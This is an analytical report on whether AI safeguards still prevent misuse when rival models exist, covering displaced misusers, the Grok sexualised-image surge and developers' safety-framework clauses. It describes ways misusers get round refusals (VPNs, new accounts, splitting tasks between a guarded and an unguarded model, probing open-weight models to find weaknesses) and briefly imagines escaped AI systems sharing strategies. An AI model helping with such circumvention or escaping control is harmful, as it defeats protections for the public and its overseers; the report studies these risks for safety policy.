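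Some state-linked users have also bypassed a block instead of switching models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer there. They could have used capable Chinese models without a VPN, and OpenAI says it cannot tell why they didn't.

The displacement share measured under weak safeguards may understate the share under strong ones, so these cases don't show that it is low. People who expect to get through with another wording or another account have little reason to learn a new tool. Z.ai left Fable only after the safeguards had stopped it, so a developer that closes the remaining loopholes should expect more of the people it blocks to leave.

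### What a developer cannot see

A developer can see misuse only on its own service. If it bans 100 people and later catches 20 of them with new accounts, the other 80 may have given up, moved to a rival, downloaded an open-weight model or come back undetected. The developer can't tell which, so its data would be compatible with anywhere from zero to 80% of the banned people having moved to another model, or more if some of the 20 also use other models.

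The published cases are also selected. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel operations for its September report, not typical ones. Its earlier analysis covered 832 accounts it had banned over a year for malicious hacking activity, but included only accounts with enough detail to study. Both choices probably favour busy, persistent users, who leave more evidence and are also more likely to look for another model. Someone who asked for malware once and gave up after a refusal would not appear in the published cases.

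In the chikungunya and Takaichi cases, the misusers kept using the guarded model for other tasks. The platform's developer had Claude write much of the code that sent questions to other models, and the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to edit a report on the campaign it had refused to plan. Someone who stopped using the guarded model entirely would not have left this kind of evidence.

Companies can learn some of what blocked users do elsewhere by sharing information. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked people whom OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed, and called this a striking example of how they "hop between models". In 2026 a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders led Anthropic to a propaganda account in Kenya. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates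 break-ins for the victims, so it can include attacks in which nobody used Gemini. None of these sources reliably reveals when someone is running a model privately.

Studies of criminal communities don't measure displacement either. They can count people who use uncensored models, but many of those people may never have tried a guarded one, so the count is weak evidence of what people do after being blocked. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) argues that essentially nobody in the criminal underground could build a leading model. It predicts that criminals will rely on mainstream and open-source models, and will get around the safeguards, retrain open models, or use AI only for the innocent-looking parts of a crime. It doesn't estimate how many will do each.

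An experiment could partly estimate the share of blocked people who move to another model. Researchers could pay volunteers to complete a harmless task that a model has been set to refuse, then record how many find another model, how long they take, and how many give up. Volunteers differ from criminals, but researchers would at least have measurements of the five steps instead of guesses.

### Displacement in suicide prevention and crime

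Until the 1960s, British homes burned coal gas, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers then moved to less toxic gas, and eventually to natural gas, for economic reasons. Kreitman (1976), in *The Coal Gas Story*, used the change to study what happens when a common means of suicide disappears. He compared suicide rates by age, sex and method in England and Wales and in Scotland from 1960 to 1971. Suicides by carbon monoxide fell in every group as the gas became safer. Suicides by other methods rose in some groups, but not by enough to cancel the fall.

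Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, followed the figures for England and Wales to 1975:

| | 1963 | 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides using domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 | −2,345 |
| Suicides by other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 | +324 |
| All suicides | 5,714 | 3,693 | −2,021 |

If displacement explains the whole increase in other methods, it cancelled about 14% of the benefit. The share of people who tried another method could have been higher, because those who survived don't appear in the table. There was also no comparison group, so the figures understate displacement if deaths by other methods would otherwise have fallen, for example because hospitals had become better at treating overdoses. The uncounted displacement would have to be very large to change the overall conclusion.

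A smaller obstacle has also had an effect. In 1998 Britain limited the number of tablets in a pack of paracetamol, a common painkiller that is dangerous in overdose. The drug remained cheap and legal, so the law added only a little effort and delay. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths and liver transplant activity in England and Wales*, compared quarterly deaths after the change with the number expected from the earlier trend. They estimated 17 fewer deaths per quarter, a 43% reduction, or 765 fewer over just over 11 years. Deaths from other kinds of poisoning did not rise to offset this reduction. A study of this kind cannot fully separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes over those years.

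Criminologists call it displacement when offenders respond to prevention by changing the place, time, target, method or type of their crimes. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Crime moved in 26% of the 574 observations in these evaluations, and in 27% it also fell in places or categories that the measure didn't cover. In the thirteen studies that allowed a comparison of sizes, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

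The 26% is the proportion of observations in which researchers found any displacement, whether 5% of the offenders had moved or 95%, so it does not measure the share of offenders who moved. Evaluators also looked most often for displacement to nearby places, whereas a person who switches models is changing method. Even so, the review is good evidence against assuming that offenders always find another way.

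### Why planned attacks may differ

Many suicidal crises are short. A person who cannot act at once may no longer want to a few hours later, so even a small delay can save a life. Someone who has planned an attack for months, however, has time to spend an afternoon setting up another model. People in a crisis also tend to strongly prefer one method over others, while for a criminal who wants working code, competent models are largely interchangeable.

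The crime evidence is somewhat closer, because burglars and thieves do plan. But it mostly concerns everyday crime, in which an offender who finds a better lock can wait for an easier opportunity. A group that has chosen a particular company to extort has more reason to overcome an obstacle. Information about easier options also spreads faster online than among burglars, since one forum post can tell thousands of people which model doesn't refuse.

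Some misuse of AI is impulsive, though. A person who wants to humiliate an ex-partner with a fake sexual image, or to send a threat while angry, may behave more like the people in the suicide-prevention studies than like a criminal gang. A refusal that delays such a person by an hour could prevent a good deal of harm, even when the alternative is free.

### Displacement by type of misuser

The evidence suggests very different shares for different people. The ranges below are rough judgements, not measurements.

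| Type of misuser | Plausible displacement share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 10–30% | Low commitment, and may not know of an alternative |
| Opportunistic criminal | 30–70% | Motivated by money, but prefers ready-made tools |
| Organised group | 70–95% | Often uses several models already |
| State | Over 90% | Has staff, computing and models of its own |

The range for casual misusers has the weakest support, because developers rarely write about them. It is based on the studies of suicide and crime, and on the number of steps an unskilled person has to complete.

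Opportunistic criminals have a reason to persist, and sellers compete to make it easy for them. But the theft of API keys and the example of Xanthorox suggest that many would rather get back into a commercial service illicitly than run a model themselves. The range is wide because one well-made criminal product could lead most of this group to switch at once.

Organised groups often have accounts with several companies before anyone blocks them. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude for the conversations, a small model from another developer to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. If one supplier had cut it off, the studio would already have known how to use the others, although a model that is good at one of these jobs may be poor at another.

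A state can replace almost any model it loses, and some states already run their own. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the finished platform runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account and acknowledged that the ban did not affect the system already in use. A Chinese researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences also ran a private model alongside Claude. The share of such users who switch models is high, but they also have a high chance of succeeding without any AI, and a ban may still slow them down.

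A developer needs to weight the share of blocked people who switch to another model by the harm they would cause. If 90% of those blocked are casual misusers, of whom 20% switch, and 10% belong to organised groups, of whom 90% switch, the average is 27%. But if the organised groups would cause nine-tenths of the harm, the average weighted by harm is 83%, so most of the danger remains even though most of the blocked people don't switch.

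### When misusers move out of sight

A closed service lets its developer watch for misuse, warn victims and alert the police. When someone misusing the service moves to a self-hosted model, no developer can see what they do next. Google admits that no direct measure prevents criminals from building their own AI tools, and instead monitors the market where criminals sell them.

This loss counts against blocking people, and in principle it can outweigh the benefit. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that misusers succeed 4% of the time with the guarded model's full help, 3% with the alternative and 1% with ordinary tools. If the developer lets 1,000 misusers continue, there are 40 successes, minus those that its monitoring helps to stop. If it blocks them all and 60% switch, there are 22 successes, and the developer has no warning of any of them. Monitoring alone would have to stop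 more than 45% of the 40 successes to do better than blocking. If 90% switch, blocking leaves 28 successes, and monitoring would have to stop more than 30%.

Few developers could count on stopping that many. An attack on a network can be over within hours, and Anthropic describes thefts that took only two or three hours. Developers can also use both measures. A blocked request is itself a warning, and a block led Anthropic to investigate the chikungunya platform. A developer can also refuse the dangerous part of a request, leave the account open, and keep watching while investigators work out who is using it.

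Fear of being monitored helps safeguards work. A person who believes that a company may read their requests and pass them to the police may not ask for help at all, or may ask only about the harmless parts of a plan and do the rest unaided. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* expects criminals to be cautious in this way. The same fear also gives them a reason to move to a private model, so monitoring probably raises the displacement share among skilled misusers while deterring some of the less skilled altogether. Xanthorox's advertising suggests that criminals will pay for privacy. Its customers believed they were using a private system, but it sent their requests to companies that could monitor them.

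## Can a better or easier product add harm when the capability already exists?

A new model can add harm even if existing models can do everything it can. If it is more reliable, more of the people who misuse it will succeed, and if it is easier to use, more people will try. Capability tests can miss both effects, because many are too short to show differences in reliability and none measures how many people would attempt misuse.

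### Small differences add up over long tasks

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task about 82% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it only about 36% of the time. A developer who tested single steps would find a gap of four points and could fairly call the two models comparable. Yet safeguards on the better model would keep 56% of their effect even if every blocked person switched to the weaker one, assuming ordinary tools never worked.

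Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general rule. If a model gets each step right with probability c, it gets n steps right in a row with probability cⁿ. The length at which its chance of success falls to s is therefore:

n = ln(s) / ln(c)

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
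|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a short test, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total of the numbers. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models also became less accurate in later turns, partly because earlier mistakes in the conversation made new ones more likely.

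Models that reason before answering did far better. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could carry out 432. If success falls to half at those lengths, the two models' accuracy per step differed by only about 0.13 percentage points.

Zhang illustrates the narrowing gap between open-weight and closed-weight models with a biology test on which gpt-oss-120b scored within 1.2 points of OpenAI's best closed model. The test doesn't measure how far apart the two models would be on a project with dozens of steps that depend on one another.

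Real tasks fit the rule only roughly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three possible curves across 10,664 runs and found that a constant failure rate per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly, so a shorter test would not have revealed the failures. In *h1* (2025), two differently trained versions of a model had nearly the same accuracy on single school maths problems (82.8% and 82.7%), but on the shortest chains of linked problems one scored 12.7% and the other 43.4%.

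It is also unclear whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant rate explained the available data on software tasks. A constant rate implies that the longest task a model completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. The data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, which found a smaller ratio, between a sixth and a quarter.

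Ord has since concluded that failure rates probably fall as a task goes on, which would make the gap between two models at 20 steps smaller than the table suggests. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. For example, if a model never fails on half its tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half, it averages 95% per step but completes 56% of 20-step tasks, rather than the 36% it would complete if every step had a 95% chance of success.

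### When retries or a skilled person close the gap

Someone who can tell that a step has failed can try it again. In the 20-step example, one retry per step raises the weaker model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99.75%, and on the whole task from 36% to 95%. The better model's success rate on the whole task rises from 82% to 99.8%, so the gap between the models shrinks from 46 points to about five.

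This works when failures are obvious and retrying takes little effort, as when an attacker tests an exploit on their own computer. Someone growing cells, however, may not discover a mistake for days.

If failures aren't obvious, a user can ask for the same step several times and let the answers vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) accepts the first answer that gets k votes ahead of the others. If there are only two possible answers and the attempts are independent, the right one wins with probability:

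cᵏ / (cᵏ + (1 − c)ᵏ)

If a model is right 95% of the time on each step, requiring one answer to lead by three votes raises its accuracy to 99.985%, enough to complete 20 steps 99.7% of the time. The paper calculates that voting could let a model complete a million steps even with an error rate close to one in ten per step.

However, voting requires someone to divide the task into small steps with answers that a program can compare, and if a model keeps making the same mistake, that mistake will win the vote. Sinha and colleagues found that pooling several answers from a small model did not match the benefit of using a larger one. Asking a model to check its own work can also lower its accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) points out that a second pass may spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. If it fixes 60% of errors but spoils 5% of correct answers, accuracy falls from 95%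 to about 93%.

A skilled person can also make up for a weaker model. An expert who catches and fixes four out of five mistakes raises the success rate per step from 95% to 99%, the same as the better model working alone. So a quality gap matters most for unskilled people attempting long tasks with little feedback, who are also the least likely to get an open-weight model running by themselves.

### Two models together

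Two models with the same overall score can be good at different things. Suppose an attack needs ten coding steps and ten research steps. One model gets coding steps right 99% of the time and research steps 80% of the time, and its rival has the opposite success rates. Either model alone completes the attack about 10% of the time, but someone who uses each for what it does best succeeds 82% of the time. If the rival is freely available, a developer who looks only at overall scores may conclude that its own safeguards achieve nothing, even though removing them would make the attack about eight times as likely to succeed.

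In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed a related effect by pairing a leading model of the time, which refused harmful requests, with a weaker open-weight model that usually didn't. The leading model did the difficult but harmless-looking parts of a task, and the weaker one did the easy, openly harmful part. On one set of coding tasks, a pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, although neither managed more than about 3% alone. The weaker model still did badly when it handled all the parts, so splitting up the task was not enough by itself.

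The leading model almost never complied with a harmful request in this experiment, but a misuser can still get help from a guarded model with requests that look innocent. Its safeguards therefore prevent less than a high refusal rate suggests. They are still useful if the weaker model does the harmful parts badly, because without them the misuser could give those parts to the leading model as well.

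Jones and colleagues expected combinations of models to become more dangerous as the models improved, and success rates generally did rise with better models. But the second model added less when the open-weight model could already do much of the task alone. Mixtral, one of the stronger open-weight models they tried, succeeded about 25% of the time alone and 31% with the best second model. The benefit of combining models may therefore shrink on tasks that open-weight models have nearly mastered.

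*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that closed-weight models can still provide uplift when open-weight ones are generally as good. A closed-weight model may run on faster hardware, come with better tools, or reason more consistently than an open-weight model that has more knowledge. An open-weight model can also help a misuser get past another model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that misusers may be able to find weaknesses in a closed-weight model by studying a similar open-weight one without being monitored.

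### Grok and the sexualised images on X

Programs and websites for making fake sexual images of real people had existed for years before the chatbot Grok started producing them in large numbers on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, belongs to the same corporate group as X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives a timeline of the features involved.

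From about April 2025, anyone on X could reply to a photograph and ask Grok's public account to edit it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a news report from May 2025 about Grok undressing women in public posts. In July, xAI introduced a model that preserved people's faces better. On 23 and 24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

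Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classified 65% as sexualised. That implies about three million of the 4.6 million images reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

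Grok produced far more publicly visible sexualized images than existing tools did. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, in which Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, while the other five leading websites averaged 79. Even if 79 is the average for each site rather than for all five combined, Grok posted about 17 times as many as the five together.

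All these figures have limits. The Center's definition of "sexualised" included swimwear and underwear, and its count didn't establish which people were real or had consented. Its estimate of 23,000 images of children comes from 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Oh's comparison leaves out images that people made with private apps and never posted. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which makes independent checks difficult. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the exact number.

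The surge also had several causes. The editing button sent people to Grok's separate website, so it doesn't directly explain the millions of images that Grok's account posted on X. Musk's post, the publicity, imitation and free access probably contributed. Weak safeguards made the surge possible. X and xAI told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, but AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that simple, direct requests were enough.

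Before the surge, xAI reasoned much like a developer who says a capability already exists. It did no separate privacy assessment for Grok's account on X because it saw the account as only "an alternative means of access" to existing features. The Commissioner disagreed because the account posts images publicly by default, while images from the separate app stay private unless the user shares them. AI Forensics found that 95% of requests to the account were replies to other people's posts, so the resulting image often appeared directly below the victim's own photograph. The same image can do much more harm there than on its creator's computer.

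### What changed after the restrictions

On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the feature had been free on X, with a daily limit, and that the separate app remained free. About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to put real people in revealing clothing.

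Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images fell significantly after the first restriction. The share showing people in minimal clothing also fell in AI Forensics' samples, from about half in late December to under 10% by 13–14 January. X reported a smaller drop to the Canadian Commissioner, saying that its measures had cut violations by about half, but it did not give the starting number.

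Part of the abuse may have moved to the Grok app and website. Subscribers with verified accounts made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterward, so most of the earlier images came from people who then had to pay or go elsewhere. Grok's website was free, and *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, found that it needed no login. Nobody outside xAI could count what people made there in private, and xAI told the Commissioner that it had no reliable way to do so either. The fall on X is therefore good evidence that restrictions reduced public abuse, but it doesn't show what share of the abuse moved elsewhere.

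Later evidence supports the same conclusion. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the magazine Wired found dozens of explicit fakes on Grok's website about five months after the surge. However, researchers told Wired that new filters seemed to have reduced the digital undressing of real people, and that fewer such images were appearing on X. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked Wired's requests, while Google's Gemini allowed one.

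In the United Kingdom, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had reached no finding by mid-October. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the European Commission was still investigating X in early December, when an EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law had assessed Grok.

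### People who would not otherwise have tried

The worked example in which safeguards prevented 16.2 successes assumed that the same 1,000 people would try whether or not the model had safeguards. Suppose instead that an unguarded, convenient product draws in 500 people who would not otherwise have tried. If they also have a 4% chance of succeeding, 60 people succeed instead of 40.

Now suppose the alternative is just as good and every blocked person switches to it. The original 1,000 people still achieve 40 successes, but the other 500 never start, so the safeguards prevent 20 successes. With a fixed number of misusers, they prevented none. The earlier formula therefore needs another term, N × v, where N is the number of people the unguarded product would draw in and v is their chance of success with it. Under the example's original assumptions, that 60% of blocked people switch and the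 alternative gives them a 3% chance of success, the safeguards prevent 16.2 + 20 = 36.2 successes.

Newcomers are probably less skilled than people who were already determined to try. If 500 newcomers each had a 1% chance of success, they would add five successes. Newcomers therefore add few successes in difficult hacking and fewer still with biological weapons. But almost anyone can make a sexualised image with a tool like Grok. If the same 500 newcomers succeeded 90% of the time, they would add 450 successes.

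N also depends on the rival product. If an equally convenient and well-known product already offered the same help without safeguards, it would have drawn in most of these people, and N would be close to zero. Knowing that an alternative exists doesn't seem to be enough to make people use it. Marsh describes posts on X that promoted other undressing tools, yet the output of the leading websites was only a small fraction of Grok's visible output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that many people lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. They wouldn't have to do this with a convenient product that has none.

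The Grok figures can't be converted directly into a value for N, because they count images rather than people. The number of images rose about fourteenfold, but prolific accounts made a substantial share of the roughly 1,600 requests that CIR sampled over one hour. Only six of the twenty most active accounts had joined X in 2025, so most weren't new accounts set up for the purpose.

An easier product can also change who gets hurt. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a message board where people request fake sexual images, cites case studies suggesting that as the technical barrier falls, targets increasingly include people the users know. Someone who would never learn to run an image model may still humiliate a classmate if doing so takes only ten seconds.

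### Harms that a rival's model does not cancel

How much an equal model elsewhere weakens a safeguard depends on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | What the amount mainly depends on | How much an equal, unguarded rival cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Planned catastrophic misuse | Whether a few determined people get capable help | Potentially most of the safeguards' effect, unless the models work better together |
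| High-volume misuse | How many people try, and how easily the results spread | Less if the rival is harder to use or less well known |
| Harm to ordinary users | How many people use the unsafe model | Almost nothing |
| Loss of control | How many unsafe systems are running | Almost nothing |

A terrorist group planning a biological attack probably cares little about convenience, but reliability may matter a great deal because the project has many steps and mistakes are hard to notice. High-volume misuse, such as fake images or crude fraud, requires little skill for any one act, and the total amount depends more on how many people find it worth the effort.

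Suppose ten million ordinary users ask one model for health advice, and it seriously harms one in 100,000 of them without safeguards and one in a million with them. The safeguards prevent 90 cases, even if an equally dangerous rival model is harming its own users. Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots that worsen users' mental health or assist suicide attempts.

A rival does matter if the safeguards irritate people so much that they leave. If a million of the ten million users moved to the unguarded rival, ten of them would come to harm there, as would nine of those who stayed. The safeguards would then prevent 81 cases instead of 90. This is a reason to make safeguards less intrusive, but dropping them would lead to all 100 cases.

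Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways its developers can no longer stop or correct. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and note that a second model like it could double the probability. If the chances are independent, two such models bring the total to 1.99%, and ten bring it to 9.6%. Another model adds much less risk only when catastrophe is already likely. If other systems had a 90% chance of causing one, another model with a 1% chance would raise the total by only 0.1 percentage points.

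Treating the models' failures as independent is a simplification. Two models with the same flaw might fail in the same circumstances, in which case the second would add less than 1%. It could also add more, because several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies or amplify one another's harmful behaviour, as Williams and colleagues warn.

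## When do company policies allow safeguards to be lowered?

Many leading AI developers have published a safety framework, which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do about them. Some of these frameworks contain a version of the four-step argument. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a framework in October 2025 and found that at least six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

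Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with competitors' models when they decide whether it is dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the comparison later, when they decide how well to protect a dangerous model, as Anthropic did until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier comparison can remove every requirement, because a company that decides its model isn't dangerous doesn't go on to consider safeguards.

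| Policy | What a rival's model can change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the model counts as dangerous | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Whether the model counts as dangerous | Available tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Whether the model counts as dangerous | Public research or existing tools already give similar help |
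| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and further conditions hold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Protection of the weights against theft | Public models with weaker security are about as capable |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Required safeguards | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
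| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high | Anthropic publishes the comparison and, if it plays a major role, gets extra approval |

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model.

Read literally, this test gives zero whenever two equivalent models exist. Suppose an attack that would kill 100 people is impossible without AI, and either of two models, A and B, would make it possible. If H is the number of deaths when certain models are available, then:

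A's contribution = H(A and B) − H(B) = 100 − 100 = 0

B's contribution is also zero, because A would still be available without it. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, although nobody would die if both were missing. If A comes out first, it is critical until B is released.

Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in the law. A person works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that the other four mines would have caused the disease even if it had taken precautions. Some courts would still hold every company liable.

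Taken literally, the test also doesn't account for changes in probability. If a group has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack without the model and a 90% chance with it, nobody can say the attack would not occur without the model. Meta may apply the test more sensibly, but Williams and colleagues found it unclear how the company uses it in practice.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes a measure that avoids the problem. The report estimates how much risk Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models. It separately estimates how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Anthropic calls the second estimate "absolute" risk, although it describes a hypothetical industry and not the actual total. By this measure, A and B would each score 100 deaths, so the risk from one could not be used to excuse the risk from the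 other.

Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, explicitly including open-weight models. Each stronger open-weight release therefore reduces the uplift that Microsoft would measure for its own next model. Microsoft's wider assessment also considers social factors and safeguards in the surrounding system.

Amazon's thresholds for hacking and weapons of mass destruction both depend on material uplift over public research or "existing tools, such as internet search". The quoted phrase could mean a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. For the novices in the earlier hacking example, the uplift is 50 points over a pre-AI baseline and zero over a post-AI baseline.

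### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, the two levels of danger in its framework, and does so without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area if it meets four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
2. It assesses that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
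3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The example from "How is the harm a safeguard prevents calculated?" shows what OpenAI would have to know. In it, the safeguards block 900 of 1,000 would-be misusers, and 60% of those blocked switch to an alternative that gives them a 3% chance of success instead of 4%. The safeguards reduce the number of people who succeed from 40 to 23.8.

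To meet the first condition, OpenAI needs evidence of the rival's capabilities and safeguards. The rival doesn't have to be equally capable, because each capability level covers a range. Models that give a 3% and a 4% chance of success could both count as High.

Judging the second condition requires knowing how many people the safeguards block, how many of them would switch, how well they would do with each option, and how much harm a success causes. In the example, dropping the safeguards would increase successes by 68%, which is hard to describe as no meaningful increase. But the clause sets no numerical threshold. If an increase of up to 5% were acceptable, OpenAI could let through only about 66 of the 900 people it blocks. Under the same limit, it could let through about 620 if the rival were equally good and 90% of blocked people switched. Dropping the safeguards altogether would still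 exceed the limit, because successes would increase by 7%.

OpenAI promises to "rigorously confirm" the facts about the rival, but only to "assess" the effect on overall risk. The facts about the rival are easier to establish, at least when its model is open-weight and anyone can test it, yet they get the stricter standard. The looser standard covers the displacement share, which nobody seems to have measured.

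The comparison also uses the situation after the rival's release as its baseline. That release raised the number of people in the example who would succeed despite the safeguards from 13 to 23.8, so OpenAI has to compare 40 with 23.8 rather than 13.

The fourth condition does not ensure that overall risk stays the same. Suppose the rival's safeguards block nobody. OpenAI could cut the number of people it blocks from 900 to 100 and still be more protective than the rival, but 38.2 people would succeed instead of 23.8, a rise of 61%. A rival with strong safeguards would set a higher minimum, but the clause applies only when the rival's safeguards are not comparable to OpenAI's, so the minimum is likely to be low. Preventing a rise in overall risk therefore depends mostly on the second condition.

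### Anthropic's clause and its replacement

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would loosen its restrictions in such a case only in consultation with government authorities.

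Anthropic adopted a broader exception in October 2024 and still had it in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, and this posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

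Anthropic justified its clause by saying that the added risk attributable to the company "would be small". OpenAI has to assess the size of the increase before it lowers a safeguard, whereas Anthropic assumed in its clause that the increase would be small. In the worked example, a rival exists and Anthropic's reasoning would apply, yet the safeguards still prevent 16.2 successes. Anthropic's clause could also take effect before the rival's model existed, because a competitor only had to be on track to pass the threshold soon.

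Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped this clause and much of the commitment it was an exception to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

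For some safeguards, Anthropic's new policy leaves less room for comparing itself with rivals than the old one did. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its protections against people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters at least as robust as its first set. The plan makes no exception if a rival offers the same help. For more advanced systems, such as AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic lists measures it will take but says it cannot guarantee a level of safety on its own.

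Competitors now matter mainly when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by its small share of that risk, the report must cover four further matters:

- how its models and protections compare with competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment
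- what benefits come from continuing
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's Board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the total risk.

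Commitments in an appendix on competitors can make Anthropic stricter. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
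| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race in which one competitor is careless. The second commitment requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so it doesn't apply if even one of them is careless. In this situation, a company is most likely to argue that its own restraint achieves little. Anthropic remains free to pause anyway, as it clarified in version 3.1 in April.

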